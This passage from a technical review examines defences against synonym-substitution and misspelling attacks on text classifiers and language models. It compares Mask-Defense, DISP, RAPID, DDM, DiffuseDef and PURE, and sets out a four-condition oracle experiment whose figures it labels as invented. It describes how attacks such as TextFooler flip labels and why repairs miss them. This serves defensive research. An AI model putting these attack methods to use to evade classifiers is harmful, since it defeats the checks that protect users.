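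In the one published example of Mask-Defense, the repair restored the correct label but left most of the altered words in place. TextFooler had changed eight words in a news item about the Irish football manager Brian Kerr, which caused the classifier to label it world news instead of sport. Mask-Defense replaced three of the eight, including "governance", which it turned back into "manager", and the label returned to sport. Another of the replacements introduced an error. The original said that players "had pulled out" of the squad, which TextFooler had changed to "ha kicked out". Mask-Defense left "kicked" in place, and BERT replaced "ha" with "were" to fit it, so the repaired item says that the players "were kicked out".

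### Which of these failures have researchers observed?

Some documented failures occurred because the defence missed an alteration. For example, LLAMOS, a chat-model defence from 2024, overlooked a sad face. Although a sad face is not a substituted word, overlooking either is the same fault.

Something similar may explain the results in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023). Gupta, Blum and colleagues trained a rewriting model, ATINTER, to restore the original text exactly, using pairs of original texts and versions altered by TextFooler, including half-finished attacks. They then attacked the rewriter and a BERT classifier together, with no limit on queries. On short film-review sentences, the share of attacks that failed rose from 4.8% to 24.0% for TextFooler, but only from 33.9% to 34.2% for BAE. Gupta and colleagues suspect this is because BAE takes its substitutes from BERT, while TextFooler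 takes them from word vectors. A rewriter trained on one source of substitutes may leave those from another in place, though these rates alone can't confirm this.

Larger rewriters stopped more attacks. Averaged over five attack methods, 21.9% of attacks failed against a rewriter with 60 million parameters and 45.9% against one with 3 billion. Some attacks therefore probably succeeded because of the limited ability of small language models, and stronger models might stop them.

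There is less direct evidence that weak replacements let a rebuilt text fool the classifier. None of the failed examples published with the defences discussed so far shows a defence finding a substituted word and then choosing too weak a replacement. The closest evidence concerns misspelled input to language models. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a detector could find the misspelled words fairly well (an F1 score of 70% to 75%) from the way they break into fragments when a model splits text into tokens. But the damage could not be undone without the clean text, because the misspellings behind most failures left nothing from which to recover the original word. A synonym does hint at the original's meaning, but it may not show how strong the original was. For example, "tremendous" could have replaced "superb", "good" or merely "big".

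The evidence is better for paraphrases that keep the harmful wording. The "not" that LLAMOS left in the review of a charming journey is a weak example because the attacker had changed the sentence's meaning.

The GPT-3.5 tests by Moraffah and colleagues are more useful. The classifier was far more accurate when the prompt gave GPT-3.5 the correct label than when it only asked for a paraphrase. GPT-3.5 could therefore write sentences that the classifier labelled correctly for many of the items on which plain paraphrasing failed. Some of the gap may come from the damage that paraphrasing ordinarily does to a text.

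A test with a stronger rewriter largely rules out that explanation, at least in the setting tested. In *Reformulation is All You Need*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o paraphrase each text, summarise it, and translate it into another language and back, then took a vote among the classifier's labels for the three versions. The method did not harm results on clean texts in this test, but its success on attacked texts depended on the kind of attack.

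| Attack | Accuracy without defence | Accuracy after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 92.1% |
| DeepWordBug (characters) | 15.5% | 89.5% |
| TextBugger (characters and words) | 27.4% | 88.8% |
| PWWS (words) | 12.3% | 82.0% |
| TextFooler (words) | 4.7% | 79.1% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the effect of misspellings, but accuracy after the two word-level attacks was still 10 and 13 points lower than on clean texts. This would make sense if GPT-4o corrects obvious spelling errors but keeps the meaning of a correctly spelled substitute. Some of the remaining errors may again come from attacks that changed the meaning of a sentence. Jiang and colleagues describe the texts as news items in one place and as short film-review sentences in another. The second description is probably right, because the accuracies without defence are close to those that Gupta and colleagues report for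 the film reviews.

An accurate paraphrase may still fool the classifier, partly because of the words that attacks introduce. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) found that these often include both rare words and words that are relatively more frequent in texts with a different label. Replacing a rare word with a common synonym may undo its effect, but if a substitute is typical of another label, its closest synonyms may be too. In the football item, "governance" probably made the text look more like political news, and a paraphrase such as "governing body" would do the same.

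Some examples suggest that altered words can spoil the repair of others, but no such failure has been documented. One example is "were kicked out". Another comes from the purification tests by Li and colleagues, where TextFooler had changed the claim that oil "can not last forever" to "can not last endless". In one purified copy, BERT had added words around "endless" to make it grammatical, producing "can not last for endless years". The classifier labelled both texts correctly, so they show that altered words can shape the infilling but not that this has kept a label wrong. Zhu and colleagues argue that attackers usually need a coordinated set of substitutions to mislead a classifier. If so, a defence will often have to repair one altered word while others are still in place.

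### Fluency, meaning and the label

A defence can produce text that is fluent and close in meaning without recovering the correct label. For example, "A slow movie but tremendous acting" reads naturally and means the same as the attacked sentence, but the classifier gives it the same wrong label.

A text rebuilt by Mask-Defense can be very similar to the attacked text and still fool the classifier. McDermott and colleagues used a sentence encoder to compare each attacked text with its rebuilt version. For Yelp reviews attacked by PWWS, the average similarity was 0.952, but the classifier still mislabelled 34.3% of the rebuilt reviews. If the average covers all 1,000 reviews, the mislabelled ones must have averaged at least 0.86, even if all the others scored 1.

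Fluent replacement words don't seem to disturb an attack any more than blanks do. Zhu and colleagues tried filling the positions that RTD-Guard had marked as suspicious with plausible words instead of leaving them masked. On news items, this made detection slightly worse under all four attacks, by between 0.3 and 1.1 points of AUC. The test measured only whether the classifier's confidence changed enough to reveal an attack, not whether it recovered the correct label.

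A defence can also recover the label without restoring the text. Guan and colleagues used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1, to measure how many words and word pairs the correctly labelled repairs shared with the original texts. The average was above 0.8 for short texts but only 0.62 for long film reviews. They left failed repairs out of the average, so it can't show whether those were less faithful. Many repairs failed against a stronger version of the attack, which gave the attacking model a few examples to imitate. This attack still succeeded on 48.6% of short film-review sentences after the defence, compared with 75.2% before it.

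Similarity to the attacked text is a particularly poor measure of whether a repair has worked. A defence that returned the attacked text unchanged would get a perfect similarity score but restore none of the correct labels.

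## Does the fault lie in finding the words or in replacing them?

When a repaired text still fools the classifier, the wrong label doesn't show whether the defence missed the altered words or replaced them badly. An experiment could separate these faults by correcting one at a time. Researchers who run an attack themselves have both the original and the attacked texts, so they can give the defence the true positions of the altered words, or supply the original word wherever the defence makes a replacement. This help is called an oracle because no defender would have it in practice.

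### The four conditions

The experiment needs four versions of the same defence. Each version replaces words either at the positions it predicts the attack changed or at the positions the attack actually changed, and takes the new words either from a language model or from the original text. The accuracies in this example are invented.

| Positions replaced | Words from a language model | Original words |
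|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the defence | 60% | 72% |
| Truly altered | 85% | 95% |

The defence as it would work in practice scores 60%. The classifier scores 95% on clean texts, so the defence falls 35 points short.

Giving the defence the true positions adds 25 points when a language model supplies the words (60% to 85%) and 23 points when the words are the originals (72% to 95%), so poor localisation accounts for 24 points on average. Supplying the original words adds 12 points at the predicted positions and 10 at the true ones, so poor replacement accounts for 11 points on average. Together, the two averages make up the 35-point gap between 60% and 95%.

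Only the two mixed conditions, in which one step is aided and the other isn't, show which fault does more damage. Localisation accounts for a loss of 24 points and replacement for 11, and the 13-point difference equals the difference between the mixed conditions' scores, 85% and 72%. An experiment that tests only the unaided defence and the fully aided one measures the total gap but can't show how much of it comes from each fault.

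### Why the order of correction matters

If the developers perfected the localisation first and the replacement second, they would credit localisation with 25 points and replacement with 10. In the opposite order, they would credit replacement with 12 and localisation with 23. Each correction looks two points better when it comes first, because either one alone would rescue some of the texts, and the first gets the credit for them. Averaging over both orders shares this credit equally.

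The four accuracies don't determine how many texts need which correction. Suppose there are 100 texts and neither correction ever spoils a text that was already right. The accuracies could then mean that 23 texts need the true positions, 10 need the original words, and 2 would be fixed by either. They could also mean that 18 need the true positions, 5 need the original words, 7 would be fixed by either, and 5 need both. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by comparing the results text by text.

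The toy sentence "a slow film but tremendous acting" can need both corrections. Suppose the defence wrongly suspects "slow", and the language model would replace "tremendous" with "decent". If we correct only the position, the defence inserts "decent", the score is −0.2 and the label stays negative. If we correct only the word, the defence replaces "slow" with "slow" and the score stays at −0.3. Only both corrections together restore "superb" and the positive label, so if we made them one at a time, whichever came second would get all the credit.

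The example also shows that using the original words makes false alarms harmless, since an unaltered position already holds its original word. In the invented experiment, some of the 12 points gained at the predicted positions could therefore come from no longer damaging unaltered words, and that damage is a localisation fault. A fifth condition would separate this effect by using the language model's words only at the predicted positions that the attacker had altered.

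The language model's replacement can even work better than the original word. If the model replaced "slow" with "short", which has a weight of zero, the toy text would score 0.7 and regain its correct label by luck, even though the defence had changed the wrong word. Restoring the original word would make the label wrong again.

Given the true positions and the original words, a defence restores exactly the text that the attacker started from. The 95% in this condition is therefore the classifier's accuracy on clean text, and any defence would reach it with the same help. It sets the size of the gap but is not evidence that the defence works. If the researchers test only texts that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, this figure is 100%.

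The researchers need to use the same attacked texts in all four conditions, because a new attack on each version would also measure how hard that version is to attack. The number of replacements could also distort the comparison. Mask-Defense, by McDermott and colleagues, stops after three words, so giving it every true position would remove that limit as well as its localisation errors.

### The closest existing experiment

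No published study seems to have run all four conditions on synonym attacks. The closest is the original DISP paper, *Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification*, in which Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2019) ran DISP normally and then with the original words restored at the positions its discriminator had flagged. They also measured accuracy on clean text, which stands in for restoring the original words at the positions the attack had actually changed. They did not test DISP's own replacements at those positions.

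The texts were film-review sentences averaging 19 words, and the classifier was BERT. Three of the attacks misspelled words by inserting, deleting or swapping letters. The fourth replaced a word with a random one, and the fifth replaced it with one of its ten nearest neighbours in an embedding space. For each sentence, Zhou and colleagues generated 50 altered versions and used one that changed the prediction. If none did, they used the version that left the classifier least confident.

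BERT's clean accuracy was 92.3%. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Attack | F1 for finding altered words | DISP | DISP with original words | Points gained from original words | Points still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted letter | 93% | 82.8% | 87.7% | 5.0 | 4.6 |
| Deleted letter | 89% | 82.8% | 86.8% | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Swapped letters | 91% | 83.0% | 88.0% | 5.0 | 4.4 |
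| Random word | 73% | 77.7% | 79.7% | 2.0 | 12.6 |
| Near neighbour | 51% | 77.8% | 79.2% | 1.4 | 13.1 |

When DISP is given the original words as replacements, its text can differ from the clean text only where it missed an altered word. The last column therefore shows the accuracy lost to missed words. For near neighbours, missed words account for 13.1 of the 14.5 points by which DISP fell short of clean accuracy, or about 90%. For misspellings, missed words and poor replacements each account for about half of the shortfall.

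The missing condition probably wouldn't overturn the result for near neighbours. DISP found 55% of the altered words, and replacing them imperfectly lowered accuracy by 1.4 points. If the words it missed were equally easy to replace, finding every altered word would increase that loss to about 2.5 points, and DISP would score about 90%. The missed words could be harder to replace, but replacement would matter as much as finding the words only if finding them all raised accuracy from 77.8% to just 79.2%.

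This is the best available evidence that the fault lies mainly in finding the words, but it comes from a weak attack on one old classifier. The attack replaces words with near neighbours in an embedding space, which need not be synonyms. In the paper's example, "Old-form moviemaking at its best" becomes "Old-form moviemaking at its way". A careful attack such as TextFooler filters out words like that. Its substitutes should be even harder to find, but they may also need different replacements.

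The results on long film reviews are harder to interpret. DISP found only 21% of the near neighbours there, yet accuracy rose from 86.2% to 93.5%, close to the clean 94.3%. The words that had flipped the label may have been much easier to find than the rest, or DISP may have corrected some labels by replacing words that the attacker had not changed. Some labels can be corrected without finding the attacked words at all. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* (2021) reports that blanking 40% of the words at random restored the correct label for about half of the attacked texts. Zhou and colleagues did not test the original words as replacements on the long reviews, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

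In the failures that Zhou and colleagues show, DISP found the misspelled words but replaced them badly. One positive sentence read "a painfulily funtny ode to gbad behavior". DISP replaced the three misspelled words with "painfully", "silly" and "one", and the classifier labelled the result negative. Zhou and colleagues suggest that DISP's network chose "silly" instead of "funny" because of the other misspellings. In another sentence, the reviewer summed up the film in one word, a misspelled "disappointment". DISP replaced it with "that", which removed the verdict.

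### Changing only the positions

A partial version of the experiment keeps the replacement rule fixed and compares ways of choosing which words to replace. Shen and colleagues did this with TextShield, which normally finds the words with the largest gradients and replaces them with common synonyms. Besides the combined noun-and-verb rule described earlier, they tried replacing only nouns, which lowered accuracy by 9 to 13 points, and only verbs, which lowered it by 13 to 16. They tuned the threshold separately for each rule, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't explain the difference.

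These comparisons measure the result of the whole repair, including the classifier's final label. They show that choosing positions poorly can lower the score by many points, even when the replacements follow the same rule. But none of the versions had the true positions, so it is unclear how much better a perfect choice would be than one based on gradients.

The question matters most for BERT-ATTACK, which still left TextShield's accuracy on news more than 30 points below its clean level. The loss could come from missed words, from synonyms that did not help, or from attacked texts that the detector passed as clean and never sent for repair. An oracle that supplies the positions of the replaced words would also have to bypass the detector, or the texts passed as clean would remain unrepaired.

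### Changing only the replacement

Zhu and colleagues tested versions of RTD-Guard that differed only in what they did with the usual five suspicious tokens. Each version masked the tokens, replaced them with an unknown-word marker, deleted them, or used a language model to fill the gaps. The table gives each version's AUC for separating attacked news items from clean ones.

| Treatment of the suspicious tokens | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
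|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 97.5% |
| Unknown-word marker | 98.0% | 97.7% | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| Deletion | 97.6% | 97.4% | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| Infilling | 98.0% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 97.2% |

The treatments never differ by more than 1.3 points. Zhu and colleagues conclude that accurate localisation matters most, and that once the detector has found the right tokens, any treatment that disrupts them works.

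This conclusion is reasonable for detection, but it doesn't answer the question for repair. RTD-Guard checks only how much the classifier's confidence changes, so a rise in confidence in the wrong label counts as much as a fall. If confidence in a wrong label falls from 97% to 60%, RTD-Guard correctly reports an attack, but the classifier still gives the wrong label.

Masking can remove a harmful word, but it can't restore the evidence that the attacker took away. In the toy sentence, masking "tremendous" only makes the score more negative. This limitation matters for repairing the text but not for detecting the attack.

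The test also lacks the comparisons needed to tell which fault matters more. All four treatments use the same predicted positions, so the table doesn't show what better positions would gain. None of them puts back the original words, so the table doesn't show how much worse infilling is than restoring those words. Most AUCs were already above 97%, so a better replacement could have improved detection only slightly.

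In three published examples, the classifier returned to the correct label with at least 96% confidence after RTD-Guard masked the suspicious tokens, so a defence can sometimes recover a label without choosing any new words. But before masking, the classifier's confidence in the wrong label was only 54%, 63% and 72%, so these texts may have been easy to repair. Zhu and colleagues don't report how often masking restored the label across the whole test set.

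### An oracle test on misspelled prompts

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (August 2026) compares a practical repair with an oracle, but it studies misspellings rather than word substitutions, and language models that answer questions rather than classifiers. The main tests used four openly available models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and further tests used larger models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.4.

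The study changes text in three ways. Keyboard slips replace a letter with one from a neighbouring key ("reason" becomes "reaspn"), and letter swaps exchange two adjacent letters ("problem" becomes "porblem"). Fillers add phrases such as "um" or "you know" without changing the existing words. The program picks words at random and doesn't search for the most harmful ones.

Misspellings lowered scores substantially, while fillers had almost no effect. At a 10% change rate, Qwen3.5-9B's score on school mathematics problems fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with keyboard slips and to 56.9% with letter swaps, but only to 84.0% with fillers. Extended reasoning didn't protect GPT-5.4 from keyboard slips, which lowered its average score across four tasks by 14.7 points with extended reasoning and 9.3 points without it.

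The proposed explanation is that a misspelled word breaks into unusual tokens, which carry the wrong content and draw attention away from the rest of the prompt. For example, a model that normally reads "problem" as one token may have to read "porblem" as several rare pieces.

The researchers tested this by restoring the content of the tokens, the pattern of attention, both or neither, using the clean prompt as an oracle. For Llama-3.1-8B on the mathematics problems, misspellings had lowered the score by 34 points. Restoring the content alone recovered 56% of this loss, restoring attention alone made it 41% worse, and restoring both recovered 71%.

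In these figures, the order of correction can matter much more than in the invented example. Correcting attention has an effect of −41% of the loss if it comes first, but +15% (from 56% to 71%) if it comes after the content. The average, −13%, suggests that restoring attention is harmful, although it seems to help once the content is right. There were only 100 questions per condition, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But in all four models, the two corrections together did significantly better than the sum of their separate effects.

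### Finding most of the misspellings was not enough

In the oracle test of repair, the researchers replaced the tokens of every misspelled word with those of the correct word. All four models returned to their clean accuracy on the mathematics problems. As in the invented experiment, this was inevitable because the models received the clean prompt again. The researchers present the result as an upper limit on what repair can achieve, rather than as a method.

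The practical defence had access only to the misspelled prompt. It flagged a word that met at least two of three criteria: being rare, improbable in context, or split into unusually many tokens. This detection step had an F1 score of 77% to 81%. The defence then replaced each flagged word with the most frequent dictionary word within two letter edits, which restored 67.0% of the corrupted words. A more cautious version, which allowed only one edit and left the word unchanged when it lacked a good candidate, restored 69.9%.

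The false-repair rate was 22% to 25%, which seems to mean that nearly a quarter of the flagged words had been correct. The repair did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the eight combinations of model and task, and significantly lowered it in one. The study argues that a wrong but fluent replacement can do more harm than a misspelling, because a misspelling at least leaves evidence of an error in the model's input.

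Letting a language model rewrite the prompt could be much worse. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 73% of yes/no questions about short passages (the BoolQ test) when the prompts contained typing errors. When the researchers had it repair the prompts first, its accuracy fell to 13%. They attribute this to the model rewriting parts of the passages that the questions depended on. Guessing would give about 50%, so many of the failures may have been unusable answers rather than wrong ones.

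The same self-repair recovered half of the loss from keyboard slips on the mathematics problems. Rewriting by a much larger, more capable model, Llama-3.3-70B, helped in only one of four cases. It recovered all of the loss from keyboard slips on BoolQ, but gained nothing after letter swaps on BoolQ or after either kind of error on mathematics.

The study concludes that detection succeeded and repair failed, but its tests don't fully support this. The researchers tested the practical defence and the full oracle, but neither of the two mixed conditions. A detector with an F1 score of about 80% still misses some words and raises false alarms, and the effect of the same dictionary repair at exactly the right positions is unknown.

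The study's conclusion that the most damaging corruptions leave no recoverable trace also applies to both finding altered words and replacing them. In the mathematics problems, a model that had been right got the answer wrong 77% of the time when the corruption hit a number, and 33% of the time otherwise. If a swap turns 48 into 84, the result is still an ordinary number, so there is no spelling error to detect and the defence fails before it reaches the replacement step. Even if it did find the change, a dictionary could not supply the original value.

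### Do the results carry over to synonyms?

The evidence on how misspellings cause errors applies poorly to word substitution, because a correctly spelled synonym should not usually break into strange tokens. One of the study's tests replaced words with others that sound alike, as speech-recognition software might. These whole-word changes caused no extra fragmentation, and Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy stayed within three points of its accuracy on unaltered text on both tasks tested. However, this test doesn't show that whole-word changes are safe, because its substitutes were not chosen to fool the model, whereas a word-level attacker tries many substitutes and keeps the harmful ones.

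The detection scores probably don't carry over either. Misspellings can be detected because they break into many tokens, but few synonyms would. DISP's F1 score was about 90% for misspellings but 51% for near neighbours in the same kind of sentence. Tuck and Verma also found that better localisation went with better detection for word-level attacks but not for their character-level attack, so the value of finding the words seems to depend on the type of change.

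Replacement is harder to compare. A misspelled word is usually spelled much like the original, and repair programs rely on this. The practical defence in the 2026 study searched within two edits, and *BERT-Defense* (2021), an earlier method for misspelled text, combines letter distance with context. "Reaspn" is one edit from "reason", but the spelling of "tremendous" gives no clue that the original word was "superb". A defence against synonyms would therefore probably restore fewer than 67% of the exact words.

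But a classifier often doesn't need the exact word. "Great" would restore the toy sentence's label as well as "superb" would, whereas a mathematics problem needs the right number. This may be why imperfect replacements affect DISP's results so little on near neighbours. Permanently losing the original word is therefore less serious for sentiment or topic labels than the study's mathematics results suggest, as long as the replacement supports the same label strongly enough.

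The study's finding that it matters which words are corrupted probably does apply to synonyms. Misspelling the relevant part of a mathematics problem lowered accuracy by 21.0 points, while misspelling an irrelevant sentence of equal length lowered it by 2.5. An F1 score weights both kinds of word equally, but a word-level attacker looks for those that affect the label. A defence could therefore find most of the altered words and still fail because it missed the one causing the wrong label. The four-condition experiment should also record which altered words the defence missed and how much each one affects the prediction.

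## Can a defence work without finding or restoring the altered words?

A defence can succeed without finding or restoring the altered words. In the attacked toy sentence, "a slow film but tremendous acting", hiding "slow" raises the score from −0.3 to 0.7 and brings back the correct label, even though the altered word, "tremendous", is still there.

Now suppose someone writes "a slow film but decent acting" and means it as a bad review. The classifier scores it −0.2 and correctly calls it negative. If a defence hides "slow", the score rises to 0.8 and the label becomes wrong. This is a false repair, in which a defence changes a clean text and makes its correct label wrong. The two reviews look nearly the same to the classifier, so a defence that corrects the attacked one by hiding "slow" will also mislabel the clean one, unless it has other evidence of which review an attacker altered.

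### Attacking the text a second time

Yang and Li (2024), in *The Best Defense is Attack*, use a detector to tell the two cases apart. Their defence, RAPID, works in four steps:

1. Before use, run TextFooler, PWWS and BAE on the training texts. Then train one model to do three jobs: label clean texts, label altered texts, and tell altered texts from clean ones.
2. Give each incoming text to this model. If the model judges the text to be clean, keep its label.
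3. If the model judges the text to be altered, assume that the label is wrong and attack the text with PWWS to change the label.
4. Make three such versions, compare the model's internal representations of them, and use the label of the version most similar to the others.

In the toy sentence, PWWS might replace "slow" with a milder synonym, such as "unhurried". If "unhurried" had a weight of −0.5, the score would rise to 0.2 and the label would return to "positive". Yang and Li illustrate RAPID with the sentence "This is the most intriguing exploration of alienation". The attacker changes "exploration" to "investigation". RAPID leaves "investigation" unchanged and replaces "intriguing" with "interesting".

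The table shows RAPID's results with BERT. The ranges cover the three attacks, which are also the ones that supplied the detector's training texts.

| Dataset | Labels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Attacked texts detected | Repair rate | Accuracy after RAPID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 2 | 94.2% | 16–44% | 81–97% | 99.99% | 93.9–94.4% |
| Film-review sentences | 2 | 91.7% | 16–35% | 79–94% | 98.6–99.9% | 89.7–89.9% |
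| News | 4 | 94.3% | 32–75% | 58–90% | 95.9–96.8% | 92.1–93.6% |
| Yahoo! questions | 10 | 76.5% | 6–28% | 82–87% | 92.5–96.3% | 69.4–73.1% |

RAPID's reported repair accuracy of up to 99.9% applies only to texts that the detector has already flagged correctly. The final accuracy, in the last column, is a better guide to how the whole system performs, but it is inconsistent with the other columns. BAE flipped the labels of about 50 in every 100 Amazon reviews, and the detector caught 81% of the attacked texts, or about 40. Even if RAPID had repaired all 40, accuracy would have risen from 44% to only about 84%, yet the paper reports 93.9%. The detection rate and the final accuracy may have been measured on different sets of texts.

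Training on attacked texts does not explain the gains by itself. A classifier trained this way but without a repair step reached 60% to 64% on news and 31% to 35% on the film-review sentences.

### When the detector is wrong

If the detector misses an attacked text, the wrong label is not corrected. The detector caught only 60% to 65% of the texts altered by CLARE, an attack that Yang and Li left out of the detector's training, and final accuracy was between 52% and 65%.

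A false alarm is worse for the individual text, because RAPID then attacks a clean text to change its label, which makes a correct label wrong. The detector raises false alarms on about 2% of clean texts, so they should lower clean accuracy by at most two points.

An attacker may also alter some words without flipping the label. Yang and Li trained the detector to flag these failed attacks as well as successful ones, but RAPID treats every flagged text as mislabelled, so it would push a correct label towards a wrong one. Their tests don't measure this, because they used the unaltered text wherever an attack failed. In principle, an attacker could change just enough words to trigger the detector and let the defence flip the label.

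### Why two labels are easier than ten

When a classifier has only two labels, changing the wrong one always gives the right one. Once the detector has correctly identified a successful attack on an Amazon review, the defence could therefore report the other label without rewriting the text. The 99.99% repair rate on Amazon reviews mostly reflects how easily PWWS can flip the label of a text that has already been attacked.

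The Yahoo! questions have ten possible labels, so a random choice among the nine left after ruling out the wrong one would be correct 11% of the time. RAPID repaired more than 92% of the flagged questions, probably because most attacks leave the true label as the second most likely, so a small push away from the wrong label usually leads back to it. In an earlier version of the paper, Yang and Li (2023) note that this kind of repair requires knowing the wrong label, and that RAPID did best on data with two labels.

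RAPID repairs the label without restoring the original text. Yang and Li used ChatGPT-3.5 to rate samples of 100 repaired texts, and it rated between 68 and 82 texts in each sample as unnatural. Because of the search involved, repairing a news item took about 1.3 seconds, compared with 8 milliseconds for classifying a clean one.

### Training the classifier to cope with gaps

Defensive Dual Masking (DDM) trains the classifier to handle masked text, since the method will mask some words that the attacker didn't alter. In *Defensive Dual Masking for Robust Adversarial Defense*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) train the classifier on ordinary texts with a row of masks inserted at the beginning, equal to 20% of the text's length. When a new text arrives, DDM masks the 20% of its tokens that were rarest in the training data and classifies the text once, without filling in the masks.

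Yang and colleagues compared this with other ways of changing the incoming text. The table shows BERT's accuracy under TextFooler with ordinary training and with the inserted masks.

| Change before classification | News, ordinary training | News, mask training | Film reviews, ordinary training | Film reviews, mask training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 38.8% | 10.3% | 31.9% |
| Mask rare words (DDM's rule) | 46.2% | 82.3% | 43.7% | 76.3% |
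| Replace rare words using a language model | 57.5% | 71.0% | 45.2% | 69.8% |
| Mask random words | 54.2% | 60.7% | 41.5% | 44.7% |
| Replace random words using a language model | 49.7% | 61.0% | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Insert masks at the start, hide nothing | 44.7% | 69.8% | 42.3% | 57.9% |

Whether filling the gaps helps depends on how the classifier was trained. Filling them raised accuracy on news from 46.2% to 57.5% with ordinary training, but lowered it from 82.3% to 71.0% with mask training. Yang and colleagues explain that a language model's wrong guesses add noise, which leaving the gaps empty avoids. A classifier trained with masks therefore seems to need no replacement words.

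More surprisingly, the last row shows that inserting masks at the start raised the mask-trained classifier's accuracy on news from 38.8% to 69.8%, although this hides none of the attacker's words. This may be partly because the classifier was trained only on texts that began with masks, so texts without them were unlike its training data. Hiding rare words still worked better, by 12.5 points on news and 18.4 on film reviews.

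DDM masks innocent words in every text, clean or attacked. In a film review altered by TextFooler, it masked about 43 tokens on average, and the attacker had changed only about 13 of these. Even so, clean accuracy stayed at 92.8% on news and rose slightly on film reviews, from 91.4% to 91.9%. Masking innocent words must therefore have rarely caused errors, or lucky corrections offset them. Masking more than 30% of the tokens weakened the defence, probably because too little of the text remained.

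The same idea can work with a chat model. Yang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B examples with inserted masks, asked it to mask suspicious words, and then had it label the masked text. On 100 news items altered by TextFooler, the model's accuracy rose from 69.4% to 86.7%.

### Cleaning up the representation instead of the words

A classifier such as BERT turns each token into a list of numbers, its hidden state, and bases the label on these. A defence can work on the hidden states and leave the words alone. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *DiffuseDef*, do this in four steps:

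1. Let BERT read the incoming text and produce its hidden states.
2. Make ten copies of the hidden states and add a little random noise to each.
3. Use a small extra network to estimate the noise in each copy and remove it, in five rounds.
4. Average the ten results and let the classifier label the average.

To train the extra network, Li and colleagues take the hidden states h of a clean text and mix them with random noise ε:

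h_t = √ᾱ_t · h + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

A larger t means a smaller ᾱ_t and therefore more noise. The network takes h_t and t as input and learns to predict ε. Training it requires no attacked texts. The method relies on the attack changing the hidden states in a way that is similar enough to random noise for the network to remove some of the change.

Under attack by TextFooler, ordinary BERT classified 10.2% of news items correctly. A version trained with small harmful shifts to its word vectors reached 54.7%, and adding DiffuseDef to that version raised accuracy to 84.5%. On unaltered text, the version with DiffuseDef scored 94.8%, compared with 94.4% for ordinary BERT. Its accuracy under attack fell to 57.1% without noise removal and to 64.2% without averaging, but only to 80.3% without the special training.

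DiffuseDef only partly restores the hidden states of attacked texts. Li and colleagues found that it reduced the cosine distance between the hidden states of clean texts and their attacked versions from 0.35 to 0.27, so more than three-quarters of the distance remained.

As with random masking, some of the protection probably comes from erratic scores that make the attacker's search harder. Fewer texts also contain a single word whose removal changes the score a lot. On news, TextFooler needed about twice as many queries, 877 instead of 426. Attacks that use the classifier's gradients did better. On film reviews, accuracy was 82.1% under TextFooler but 28.2% under one such attack, SemAttack, which was still far above the 1.3% for ordinary BERT.

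DiffuseDef needs nearly six times as much computation per text as BERT alone, whereas running all of BERT on ten copies would need ten times as much.

### Removing one direction

PURE makes a simpler change to the hidden states. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence*, arrange a text's final hidden states as a matrix X, with one row per token. They find the direction v₁ that accounts for more of the matrix than any other, and subtract it from every row:

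X ← X − (Xv₁)v₁ᵀ

Wang and colleagues train the classifier in the ordinary way, but with a built-in step that spreads its hidden states more evenly. Frequent words tend to line up with the dominant direction of these states, which usually carries little information about the label. The researchers suggest that a more even spread leaves fewer places where a small change to a text can change its predicted label.

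On film-review sentences attacked with TextFooler, PURE raised BERT's accuracy from 6.3% to 30.4%. The best of the nine other defences in the comparison reached 18.1%. PURE therefore helps, but an attacker can still cause errors on most of these sentences. Accuracy on clean text fell only slightly for the film reviews, from 92.1% to 90.9%, but by 3.5 points for a collection of customer reviews.

PURE did much worse with Qwen2.5, a more recent generative model. Removing one direction raised accuracy under TextFooler only from 5.7% to 9.1%, and gave no gain under PWWS. Removing three directions raised accuracy under TextFooler to 13.2%. Removing five added almost nothing more and lowered clean accuracy by nearly six points in total. Wang and colleagues think the attacker's changes affect several dominant directions in such models. A defence that works on BERT's hidden states may not carry over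 to newer models.

### Moving a text back among the clean ones

In *Breaking the Adversarial Robustness-Performance Trade-off in Text Classification via Manifold Purification*, Dang and Ma (2026) treat the embeddings of clean texts as points on a curved surface, or manifold. Their system learns where clean texts lie on this surface and how densely. If an incoming text's embedding falls outside the usual region, the system moves it back to the surface along the shortest path, and the classifier labels the corrected embedding. Dang and Ma report better robustness than earlier methods on three datasets and slightly higher accuracy on clean texts.

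The system doesn't have to identify which words changed, but it still has to detect which texts look unusual. Moving a text to the nearest clean point also may not restore the right label. If an attack has moved a positive review well into the region of negative ones, the nearest clean point may be a negative review.

### Evening out the influence of words

Another approach is to prevent any single word from having too much influence on the prediction. In the toy review, "superb" supplies nearly all the evidence for "positive", so replacing it with a weak synonym is enough to flip the label. If three words each supplied a third of that evidence, the attacker would have to weaken more than one of them. SIWCon, a training method from 2023, adds a loss term that pushes less important words to influence the prediction about as much as more important ones.

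Yang and colleagues collected uneven results for SIWCon. Under TextFooler, its accuracy on film-review sentences from the MR collection was 30.7%, compared with 6.5% for ordinary BERT. On news, the figures were 19.7% and 19.1%, and on long film reviews both models scored 10.3%. Yang and colleagues took most of the figures for other defences from the original papers, so the attack settings may have differed.

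Evening out the influence of words also has a limit. In "a slow film but superb acting", "superb" is the main sign that the review is positive, so a classifier that gave it no more influence than "film" would misclassify the review.

### Proving that no substitution works

A certified defence doesn't need to find the altered words because its proof covers every position at once. For S-GBT, Bouri and colleagues derive a limit on how far a network's output F can move when substitutions change its inputs by δ:

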